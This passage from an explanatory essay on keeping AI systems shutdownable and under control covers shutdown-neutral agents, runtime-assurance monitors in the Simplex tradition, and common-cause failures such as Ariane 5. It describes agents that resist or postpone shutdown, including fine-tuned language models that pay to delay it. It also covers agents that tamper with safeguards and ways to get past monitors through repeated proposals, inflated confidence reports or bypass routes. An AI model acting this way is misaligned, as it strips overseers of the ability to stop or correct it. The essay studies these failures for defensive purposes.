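An agent can also break an interlock by accident. The planning world should differ from reality only in lacking the interlocks, but learning errors add other differences. The warehouse robot might push a crate against a wall without knowing that the receiver for the stop signal is mounted there. Many learning systems also try random actions to discover their effects, and one of those actions could hit the receiver. Holtman points out that almost any AI that learns while it runs can fail in these ways, and that no known technique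 reduces the risk to zero.

One of Holtman's partial remedies is to surround the AI's computer with sensors like those in a burglar alarm and penalise the AI for setting them off. Suppose the AI could gain at most *B* by tampering. With a penalty of 200*B* and a 1% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2*B*, so tampering isn't worthwhile. But if the AI wrongly puts the chance of detection at 0.1%, it expects a penalty of only 0.2*B*, and tampering can seem worthwhile. Holtman recommends several redundant safety mechanisms and layers of oversight, so that they are unlikely to all fail at once.

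### Helpers that nobody can stop

An AI might build or program other agents to help it. Holtman's agent would do this to score more in the planning world. Interlocks serve no purpose there, so the agent has no reason to build them into the helper. When someone presses the button, the agent stops but the helper keeps running.

The utility ceiling helps a little, because the agent's expected utility includes whatever the helper would achieve. If the total passes the ceiling while the agent is still building the helper, the agent stops before finishing it, but if that happens later, the agent stops and the helper keeps running. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping every helper in an emergency as unsolved.

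Meeting a formal definition of corrigibility may not make an agent corrigible enough. Holtman's 2020 paper presents an agent that provably satisfies all five of the 2015 conditions, including the one about subagents. It also refers to later work on a case where an agent satisfies all five and is still less corrigible than desired.

Nayebi wants designers to ensure that every helper inherits its maker's safety goals. If an attacker then alters a helper, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever break the rules. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which means deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, and that is known to be impossible in general. Nayebi shows that checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

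### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Each action leads to some mix of two prospects, what the agent expects after a press and what it expects without one. Thorstad sets out the six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
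- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes it is indifferent between.
- It plans by working backwards from what it predicts it will do later.
- It doesn't care about interfering with the button as such, only about what follows.

An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its off switch isn't pressed will prevent a press, because that makes the outcome it prefers more likely, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will cause one. Many agents will expect to achieve more by staying on, so many will resist being switched off.

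Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between the two prospects. It has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. A warehouse robot of this kind would rather deliver twelve pallets than ten in an eight-hour run, but would have no preference between ten pallets in eight hours and twelve in nine.

Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent will take whichever option comes with a small bonus, which is how utility indifference fails. The robot with no preference between an eight-hour run and a nine-hour one still has none if the longer run includes another pallet, and if it has to choose, it chooses at random.

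An agent can usually change only the odds of being shut down at various times. For these cases, Thornley uses some further conditions to derive a property called Neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) compares such an agent to one that maximises expected utility while being certain that it can't affect those odds. In that respect it resembles Holtman's simulated planner.

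By the definition of Neutrality, an agent takes any option that is better at one length, however slightly, and no worse at the others, even if that option also makes shutdown less likely. A neutral robot will therefore drive down the aisle behind the racking if that route is shorter and some chance of an early stop remains, but it won't make a detour to get there.

### Training agents to be neutral

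Cullen and colleagues tested whether training can produce such agents, after Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, had tried the method on simpler ones. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins until it shuts down after a set number of steps. It can delay the shutdown by moving onto a button. It plays the same grid 32 times and can't tell one run from another. In run *i*, a coin worth *c* earns it

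*λ*<sup>*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> · *c*/*m*.

Here *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *n* is how many earlier runs had the chosen length, and *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose *λ* is 0.8, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one four times in a row. It would get 64% of the normal reward for a fifth long run and 156% for a short one. The agent can't alternate between lengths, because it doesn't know which run it is in. It does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can in that time.

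The researchers used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested the agents on new grids. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing both equally often. The agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, while agents with ordinary rewards scored 0. A score of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time. To the researchers' surprise, the neutral agents also collected more of the coins available for the length they chose, 74% against 67% and 64%. The researchers suspect the randomness kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

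The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports fine-tuning two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. In one prompt, which asks for a policy memo, the model can keep the default run of 40,000 timesteps and score 7 or 6, or request 60,000 and score 10 or 8. Before training, Qwen chose the longer runs with a probability of 99.5% and Llama with a probability of 79%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50% on new kinds of task, and the models almost never chose the lower-scoring of two options with the same length.

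A harder test used 500 prompts in which the model could postpone its shutdown by accepting a lower score. In one, it is drafting a mayor's speech and has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can use some of its time to change those chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so an ordinary maximiser would do it, but a neutral agent would not, because its score would be lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

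| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to postpone shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The change is encouraging because the models had never trained on prompts with uncertain shutdown times. But the second row applies only to a model that always gives its most likely answer. A model that samples its answers according to their probabilities would still accept a lower score to delay shutdown on 30% or 23% of the prompts. The prompts also stated every probability and score, so the models didn't have to work out which actions would delay a shutdown. An AI that got this wrong could delay a shutdown without realising it, even if its preferences were neutral.

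Cullen and colleagues see the method as a backstop for an AI that has learned bad goals. It is useful in that role only if neutrality is easier to instil reliably than good goals. They expect this because the length of a run is easy to observe and reward accurately, but they haven't tested it yet.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that the method makes agents worse at their jobs. The usefulness score measures only how well the agent did for the length it chose, so an agent can get a perfect score while passing up a much longer and more productive run. Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which says that you will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. That argument ignores the effect of paying on whether you go to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores the effect of pressing the button on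 how long it has to work. The agent chooses between the lengths at random no matter how many extra coins a longer run offers, so the loss has no upper limit.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from ordinary usefulness. They cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful when shutdown times are uncertain, and plan to test it. An agent that takes the odds of shutdown as fixed can still plan sensibly for them, so the random choices in the grids probably exaggerate how much usefulness is lost by making agents neutral.

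Thorstad's objection still holds wherever staying on is part of the job. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, the neutral warehouse robot has no reason to detour to the charger. People could schedule the charging themselves, which seems a small burden for a pallet carrier. The burden would be greater for an AI that has to keep itself running for months without supervision.

### One reward function or five

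Nayebi proved in 2025 that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises expected reward meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent gets 0 for ever once it shuts down, it can rewire its reward signal to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward, and some states that people regard as catastrophic still give it a positive reward. Such an agent won't shut down if it expects more than 0 from carrying on, and it chooses the rewired signal over any genuine reward.

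The result doesn't rule out Holtman's design, where the agent maximises reward only in the planning world and a separate rule can stop it in the real one. It also doesn't rule out Thornley's, because an agent that lacks preferences between some outcomes isn't maximising a single reward.

Nayebi's own alternative is the AI with five goals in order of priority. The AI scores +1 for deference if it waits for a person's approval and −1 if it acts without it. Designers cap the task reward and give deference so much weight that this difference of 2 outweighs anything the AI could gain on truthfulness, low impact and the task combined.

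The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker than the one for a single decision. Nayebi requires the safety margin for the low-impact goal to exceed 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the combined weight of all the goals, where *γ* is the discount factor. The margin is smaller than that goal's own weight, and the combined weight is more than four times that weight. So *γ* must be below 1/9, which means each step counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before. The bound on the probability of failure also multiplies the AI's learning and planning errors by a factor that, with *γ* that low, is more than 7,000 over five steps and more than 400 million over ten.

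The goal of preserving access to the switch depends on the AI's beliefs. The AI scores each action by how much it expects the action to change the probability that the switch works. A robot that doesn't know steel racking blocks radio would expect no change from driving behind the racking, give that action a perfect score and do it.

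## The case for a small verified override outside the AI

The warehouse robot drives behind the racking because its world model leaves out the fact that steel blocks radio, though it reasons correctly from that model. Designers of an external override assume that the AI may propose any action, and they build a small mechanism that keeps the system safe anyway, without trying to correct the AI's beliefs or change its goals. The best-known mechanism of this kind, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s, when the untrusted component was usually a software upgrade.

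### Upgrades that nobody wanted to install

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a factory's yield and quality. It required only a small change to the control software, but the line manager did not want to make it. The technician who wrote the programs had left the company, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

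Critical systems usually ran copies of one program on several computers and used the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, because every copy contains the mistake. Majority voting also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the two old ones outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the two upgraded computers outvote the old one.

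The Simplex architecture avoids the paradox by allowing components to meet the same requirements without producing the same output. Sha and colleagues call such components analytically redundant. An aircraft's oxygen masks and pressurised cabin, for example, work quite differently, but both give passengers enough oxygen to stay alive. Sha and colleagues therefore judged a new controller by whether the machinery stayed within safe limits, even if the controller's commands differed from the old one's.

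The trusted part of the 1995 design is a safety unit with a simple controller. New programs can communicate only with one another and with the safety unit, which handles everything else and can therefore hold a misbehaving program in a safe state.

In a demonstration by Sha and colleagues, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving to catch it. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. A second prototype used three computers, and even a saboteur with full administrative access to one of them could not degrade the control. This difference matters for an AI that might tamper with its safeguards, because the single computer was protected only against faults in the application software, and protection against sabotage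 required separate machines.

Seto, Sha and colleagues presented the architecture to control engineers in 1998, and Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

### The slow sorter and the fast one

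In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with two sorting programs. Bubble Sort is slow but simple enough to verify mathematically. ComplexFastSort is much faster, but nobody has managed to verify it. For a million items, Bubble Sort can need about 500 billion comparisons, while a fast method needs roughly 20 million.

The combined system works like this:

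1. The fast program receives the list, but a verified object called "permute" lets it only rearrange the items. It can't change, add or delete any.
2. A timer starts. Engineers set the limit according to how fast the program is supposed to be.
3. If the program finishes in time, "permute" goes through the list once and checks that the items are in order. For a million items, this takes 999,999 comparisons.
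4. If the list is in order, the system outputs it. If it isn't, or if time runs out, Bubble Sort does the job.

The first step is needed because a faulty program could otherwise discard the list and return the numbers from one to a million, which are in order. With this step, the output is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that this holds even if a person does the fast sorting by hand. In the worst case, the system loses the time spent on the fast program and the check, then runs at Bubble Sort's speed.

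A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Sha's monitor therefore checks only where the command would lead. It rejects the command if the system might then become unstable. Otherwise it allows the command, even if it is wrong, because the backup controller could still recover. Engineers have to calculate where recovery stops being possible, and the scheme's safety depends on that calculation being correct.

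Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses simpler control laws (the formulas that turn pilot inputs and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces). Boeing developed these laws for the 747, and they had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second controller can handle, so that the second can take over at any time.

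### Protection, timeliness and fault tolerance

Sha sets three conditions for such a design. Engineers have to verify each one under a fault model, a list of the faults they assume can happen.

1. **Protection.** Faults in the unverified component can't corrupt the simple one or the software that connects them.
2. **Timeliness.** The simple component always runs within its time limits.
3. **Fault tolerance.** The simple component works correctly despite every fault in the fault model.

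If the warehouse robot's camera software can overwrite the memory that its braking program uses, the design violates the first condition. If the camera software uses so much processor time that the braking program runs late, it violates the second. The 1995 design protected memory by running modules in their own address spaces, which other programs can't write to. Engineers could protect timing by either giving the safety unit priority on the processor or counting how much processor time the other programs used. Sha and colleagues later worked on putting the simple controller onto a configurable chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it.

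None of the three conditions concerns the primary controller's goals or beliefs. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify a patient, who may be confused or in severe pain, so the pump has to be safe even when the patient presses the button at the wrong time. The third condition is the hardest to be sure of, because a fault that nobody listed could still disable the backup.

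### What the aviation standard requires

ASTM, an international standards organisation, sets requirements for a similar architecture in aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The standard, first approved in 2017, is mainly for unmanned aircraft. It gives manufacturers a way to use components that have not gone through the usual aerospace design checks, including machine learning. It calls such a component the complex function.

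| ASTM's term | Role | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use it | Clean up all data from untrusted sources and check all data for consistency |
| Safety monitor | Monitor | Detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of a safe state, and select exactly one source of commands at a time |
| Switch | Connects the selected source to the aircraft | Accept selections only from the safety monitor, and always pass on exactly one source |
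| Recovery function | Backup controller | Use only trusted data, have a command ready when selected, and keep the system within its limits |

Designers also have to account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They have to work out the system's coverage, which is the set of situations where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it, and use the system only there. In return, the 2021 edition lets manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval, which would have solved the line manager's problem.

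ASTM gives less attention to Sha's first condition. It recommends partitioning, which keeps components from interfering with one another, but doesn't list it among the numbered requirements. It also leaves engineers to consider hardware and software integration separately. A diagram with all the required components therefore doesn't show that the AI can't crash the computer its monitor runs on, so engineers have to establish that by other means.

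### A guarantee that holds for any AI

Hobbs and colleagues write that an assured safety mechanism works regardless of the primary controller, so engineers can change the controller without repeating the verification. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out exactly when this is true. They call the AI a generator, because all it does is propose actions. It might be a language model, a trained policy or a saboteur. They assume the worst case, in which the generator may know the true state of the world, every sensor error up to that moment, and which actions the monitor has just permitted.

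An action is viable, in their terms, if it keeps the system safe and leaves the backup able to take over. For the warehouse robot, this means the brakes can still stop it before it reaches anyone. Before each decision, the monitor computes a set of permitted actions. If the AI proposes an action in the set, the machinery carries it out; otherwise, the backup takes over.

The first part of their main theorem concerns a single decision. With the worst possible AI, the probability of carrying out a proposal that isn't viable equals the probability that the permitted set contains such an action. The AI can only choose from the set or trigger the backup, so it can't do any harm if everything in the set is viable. But if even one action in the set isn't viable, a hostile AI that knows this will propose it.

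The second part extends the guarantee to a whole period of operation. Combined with a further result about estimating the state of the system, it implies that the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most

Γ + Σ *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> + *η*.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the range the monitor treats as possible. *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability that, at step *t*, the monitor permits an action that is unviable for at least one state in that range. *η* is the probability that the design-stage safety case fails, for example because the brakes don't hold.

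Suppose a laser scanner on the robot marks out a region where a person might be, and the worker stays inside it for the whole trip on all but one trip in 10,000. The monitor permits only commands that would be viable wherever in the region the worker was kneeling. It finds these commands with a deterministic calculation that engineers have proved correct, so every *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> is zero. If the brakes also fail on one trip in 10,000, the robot hits the worker on at most two trips in 10,000.

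No term in the sum describes the AI, so the limit on the danger stays the same if someone installs a different AI halfway through the trip, even a hostile one. A poor AI will get less done, because the backup will keep taking over. The original Simplex architecture is a special case in which the monitor knows the state exactly and applies a fixed rule, which leaves only *η* in the sum. In a second theorem, Wan and colleagues derive a limit on how reliable and useful any monitor can be when the state isn't known exactly.

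The proof shows that certifying the whole set is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee about proposals that holds for every AI. It is sufficient but not necessary for actual safety, because an action the engineers couldn't certify might still be harmless.

### Why checking one action at a time isn't enough

It might seem simpler to test each action as the AI proposes it. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5% of bad actions, and the robot proposes a different route each time the monitor rejects one. If all the routes are bad and the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

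1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>

after *k* tries. That is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The AI doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. Many modern planners work by generating a large number of candidates and using one that passes.

The errors needn't be independent. If the test makes the same mistake about every route, the probability that a bad route gets through stays at 5% even after 50 tries. If its mistakes never coincide, the probability is 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. An engineer who knows only the 5% figure can't tell which of these cases applies.

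A stricter test would help against an AI that keeps trying. If the test passed only 0.1% of bad actions and the monitor allowed at most 50 tries, the probability that a bad action got through would be no more than 5%. But an AI that could predict the monitor's mistakes wouldn't need to retry. It would search for a bad action that the test would pass and propose that one first.

With the laser scanner, by contrast, all the permitted commands depend on one estimate of the region where the worker might be. If the worker is inside that region, every permitted command is viable, and the robot can try any number of them. If the worker is outside it, several permitted commands may be dangerous at once, but this is the case on only one trip in 10,000, however many commands the robot tries.

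The AI's choices could still affect how often the scanner makes errors. If engineers measured those errors on the old robot's usual routes, and the new AI prefers an aisle full of reflective plastic wrapping, errors could become more common without anybody touching the scanner. Wan and colleagues therefore require the error limit to hold whichever AI is choosing the actions. They note that calibrating a monitor on recordings of one controller does not by itself achieve this.

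### Reported confidence and other ways around the monitor

To reduce unnecessary stops, an engineer might let the robot skip the check when it reports that it is very sure the way is clear. Wan and colleagues show that this exception removes the guarantee. A hostile AI would always report the highest confidence, so it would never face the check. No limit below 100% on the probability of carrying out a bad action would then hold for every AI.

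An honest robot can cause the same failure. The warehouse robot puts the chance that someone is on the dock at one in 10,000, so it is 99.99% sure that the dock is empty. An exception for robots that are more than 99.9% sure would switch off the check on the trip where the camera has missed the worker, because the override would again depend on the belief it was meant to guard against.

The monitor can still use information from the AI as long as the guarantee holds whatever the AI reports. For example, it might permit only those certified actions that the AI also recommends, which can shrink the permitted set but can't add a dangerous action to it. The monitor could also be more cautious than usual when the AI reports doubt, but it shouldn't be less cautious when the AI reports confidence.

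The theorem also requires that the AI have no route to the machinery except through the monitor (the no-bypass condition). If the AI can send commands directly to the motors on 1% of occasions, a hostile AI can carry out a bad action on those occasions, however good the monitor is. Likewise, the hard-coded shutdown in Carey's games became worthless once the AI could get around it.

The condition covers more than the robot's own motors. If the robot can also send instructions to a conveyor belt, it has a second way to hurt someone, and that path needs a monitor too. But the theorem covers only one monitor on one path. Wan and colleagues say that engineers would have to redo part of the risk calculation for several monitors on separate paths, because the information one monitor needs may depend on what the others do.

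The theorem therefore answers only part of the objection from Soares and colleagues, who warned against building an AI that wants to resist its creators but can't. Choosing its proposals cleverly won't get an AI past the monitor, since the theorem already assumes that it will do this. But it could damage the scanner, rewrite the monitor's program or find a route to the motors that the engineers missed. The proof assumes that it can't do any of these things, and a more capable AI is more likely to find one that it can do.

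### Failures that happen together

Hobbs and colleagues don't see runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. ASTM likewise advises designers not to use it to make up for poor design. The guarantee is meant to hold for any AI, but engineers can never be sure they have met all its conditions, so it is safer to need the override rarely.

Multiplying the failure rates of the AI and the override gives the combined risk only if their failures are unrelated. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in a thousand, and the override fails on one in a thousand of the occasions when it has to act. If the failures are unrelated, the robot should hurt someone on only one trip in a million. But if whatever misleads the AI also disables the override, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the rate is one trip in a thousand, the same as with no override.

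Wan and colleagues derive their limit without this multiplication, since they already assume that the AI may be as bad as possible. But the limit can still be wrong if engineers overlook a common cause when they estimate how often the scanner or the brakes fail.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It had two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, one active and the other running as a backup. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to specification and design errors in the units' software. The units had identical hardware and software, so the backup contained the same errors.

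The failure started in a part of the software that aligned the unit before launch. It did nothing useful after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of a requirement for the older Ariane 4. One of its values depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value had never come close to that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value became too large to convert.

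The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. The backup unit failed first, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer tried to switch to the backup but couldn't, because the backup had already shut down. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke apart.

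Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they thought it had a large safety margin. Nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's planned flight path, which was missing from the unit's specification. The full-system simulations used a software substitute for the units. A test with realistic inputs would have exposed the fault.

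The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the decision to shut down the processor to a culture that considered only random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit that breaks at random makes sense because the other can take over, but a design error affects both. In Sha's terms, the backup tolerated the faults in its fault model, which left out software mistakes. The board recommended instead assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. The European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (1996), says that the agency would modify the units so that they no longer shut down when they detect a fault.

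Ariane 5's backup was a copy of the active unit, so this was not a Simplex design. The Boeing 777's second controller differs from its first, so the two are less likely to contain the same mistake. But the Ariane 5 failure weakens one argument for the 777's design, that the older control laws had been used successfully for decades. The software that destroyed Ariane 5 had also worked well on Ariane 4, and a backup may have to work in conditions that its record doesn't cover.

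### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

The obvious remedy is to have different people write the primary program and the backup. In the 1980s, many engineers assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson gave the same specification for a simple anti-missile system to nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of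 another program that had already gone through several million tests.

The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, we would expect about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 of a million tests, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936, including all 323 that program 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same test. Program 20 would have looked more than 99.9% reliable, but as a backup for program 8 it would have failed every time it was needed.

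Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Experience didn't prevent shared faults, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

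Knight and Leveson say that their result might not extend to other programs. Their programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and students wrote them, although some of the students had worked as professionals. Supporters of the multiple-version approach criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of these critics had misdescribed it, and that it had examined only whether versions fail independently. They concluded that engineers can't calculate the value of a second version by multiplying failure rates, but they never claimed that a second version is useless. The 323 shared failures seem enough to establish their conclusion.

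### What a simple backup still shares with the AI

Simplex relies less on luck than the multiple-version approach does. Its backup is different from the primary controller because it has an easier job, and engineers verify it instead of hoping that its mistakes will fall in different places. Sha's 2001 article supports this with a rough model in which a program runs for a time *t* without failing with probability

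e<sup>−*kCt*/*E*</sup>.

Here *C* is the program's complexity, *E* is the effort that goes into making it reliable, and *k* is a constant. If engineers divide a fixed amount of effort equally among three versions, each has three times the failure rate it would have if it got all the effort. For the same effort, a backup that is a tenth as complex has a tenth of the failure rate. The model explains why one simple backup can be a better use of effort than several complicated ones, though it is too simple to predict real failure rates.

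But verification can't remove every cause of failure shared with the AI. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and the specification may contain the same mistake as the AI. Even if engineers had proved that Ariane's backup unit met its specification, they would still have lost the rocket, because the specification left out the new flight path and required the shutdown.

The backup may also share sensors, power or physical surroundings with the AI. In the warehouse, a burst steam pipe could hide the kneeling worker from the robot's camera, interfere with its laser scanner and wet the floor so the brakes take longer to stop it. The camera software, the scanner and the brakes could all fail on the same trip even if they came from three different companies. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for causes that could affect several components at once and change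 the design to remove them or make them less likely, rather than counting on separate designs to prevent such failures.

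## How a monitor decides when to take over

The switching logic is the rule that determines when the monitor takes control from the AI and when it returns it. A backup controller is useless if it takes over too late. Even perfect brakes won't save a vehicle moving at full speed a metre from a wall. But if the monitor intervenes too early, the AI hardly gets to act. For a simple machine, engineers can calculate the last safe moment to take over exactly.

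### When braking still works

Suppose a vehicle is driving straight at a wall and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s each second. The only safety rule is that it must not hit the wall. A vehicle that hasn't hit the wall yet is breaking no rule, but it may already be too late to stop it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

The monitor therefore needs to know the recoverable region, which contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. Here the backup is full braking. A vehicle moving at speed *v* needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, so at distance *d* it is recoverable if

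*v*² ≤ 2*d*.

At 8 m from the wall, the highest recoverable speed is 4 m/s. At 5 m/s the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop, so it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately.

The difference *h* = 2*d* − *v*² measures the remaining margin. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. During full braking, 2*d* and *v*² both fall at the rate 2*v*, so the margin doesn't change. A vehicle that starts to brake inside the region therefore stays inside it until it stops. Hobbs and colleagues call this property forward invariance, and their guarantees depend on it.

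The recoverable region depends on the backup as well as on the wall. With brakes half as strong, the condition becomes *v*² ≤ *d*, and the limit at 8 m falls to about 2.8 m/s. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the region for one backup and one set of safety rules, which can include deadlines. In one of the paper's test systems, a pair of connected water tanks, the controller has to bring the level in the second tank back up to 0.3 m within 30 units of time if it falls below 0.12 m. A nearly empty tank is then recoverable only while the backup still has time to refill it.

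### Allowing for the time between checks

A monitor that watched the vehicle continuously could wait until the margin reached zero, but real monitors check at intervals, and the AI can do a lot of damage between checks. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rule in which the monitor predicts, at each check, what state the AI's command will put the system in by the next check. The monitor allows the command only if the system could recover from that state.

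Suppose the monitor checks every half second and the AI keeps accelerating towards the wall at 1 m/s². Two vehicles 8 m from the wall, with only a small difference in speed, get different treatment:

| Speed now | State at the next check | *v*² then | 2*d* then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s | 6.375 m, 3.5 m/s | 12.25 | 12.75 | The AI may continue |
| 3.2 m/s | 6.275 m, 3.7 m/s | 13.69 | 12.55 | The backup takes over |

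The faster vehicle is well inside the recoverable region, since 3.2² is 10.24, which is less than 2*d* = 16. If it brakes now, it will stop 2.88 m short of the wall. If the monitor waits for the next check, the vehicle will hit the wall at about 1.1 m/s, even if it brakes fully from then on. At 8 m, half-second checks lower the speed at which the monitor has to act from 4 m/s to about 3.1 m/s. With ten checks a second, that speed would be about 3.8 m/s.

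At each check, the monitor either confirms that the AI's command keeps the next state recoverable and allows it, or switches to the backup, which keeps the vehicle in the recoverable region. A vehicle that starts inside the region therefore never leaves it, whatever the AI commands, provided that the monitor's sensors and its model of the vehicle are accurate.

A simpler rule is to let the backup take over whenever the margin *h* falls to a fixed threshold. Hobbs and colleagues give a formula for this, but the inequality is reversed. It would give the backup control whenever the margin was at or above the threshold, and the AI control only near the edge. Their explanation makes clear that they mean the opposite. Their formula for monitors that simulate the backup appears to contain the same error.

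A fixed threshold has to cover the worst case. In half a second of acceleration from speed *v*, the margin shrinks by 2*v* + 0.5, which is 8.5 at 4 m/s. A vehicle moving at 1 m/s would have to hand over control 4.75 m from the wall, although the predictive rule would let it continue to 1.75 m.

### Calculating the region in advance or simulating the backup

The vehicle's motion is simple enough that one short formula describes its recoverable region. For a more complicated machine, engineers can use software to search for a suitable region before it goes into service. The monitor then only has to check whether a state lies inside that region. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that these methods don't scale well to systems with many variables and may find regions much smaller than the true recoverable region.

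The alternative is to simulate the backup while the system is running. At each check, the monitor simulates the backup taking over from the state that the AI's command would lead to. From 6.275 m and 3.7 m/s, the simulated vehicle is still moving when it reaches the wall, so the monitor rejects the command. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, works this way.

Such a simulation can't go on for ever, so it has to end in a state that engineers already know is safe indefinitely. For example, a ground vehicle could stand still clear of any obstacle, an aeroplane could circle, and a spacecraft could enter an orbit where it keeps its distance from other craft.

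Simulation is better suited to change. If someone parks a trailer in front of the wall, the monitor only has to add the trailer to the simulation, whereas a region calculated in advance would be out of date. But the monitor needs enough computing power to finish the simulation at every check, and predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. The simulation also examines only separate moments, so it could miss a brief violation between them. Hobbs and colleagues suggest smaller time steps or stricter limits to deal with this.

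Designers can combine the two methods. If they have already shown that the vehicle is recoverable at 1 m/s with half a metre to go, the simulation can stop as soon as it reaches that state. Calculating a larger recoverable region in advance allows shorter simulations.

*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) describes an early method that does part of its reachability analysis in advance and part during operation. Reachability analysis calculates all the states that a system could get into, instead of following a single predicted path. For an inverted pendulum with limited motor power, the method could verify a region more than twice as large as a previous method had allowed. The program also ran on small embedded processors, which the paper describes as a first for this type of calculation. Later, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous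 CPS* (2022) replaced advance verification of the backup itself with checks during operation.

### Making the smallest safe change

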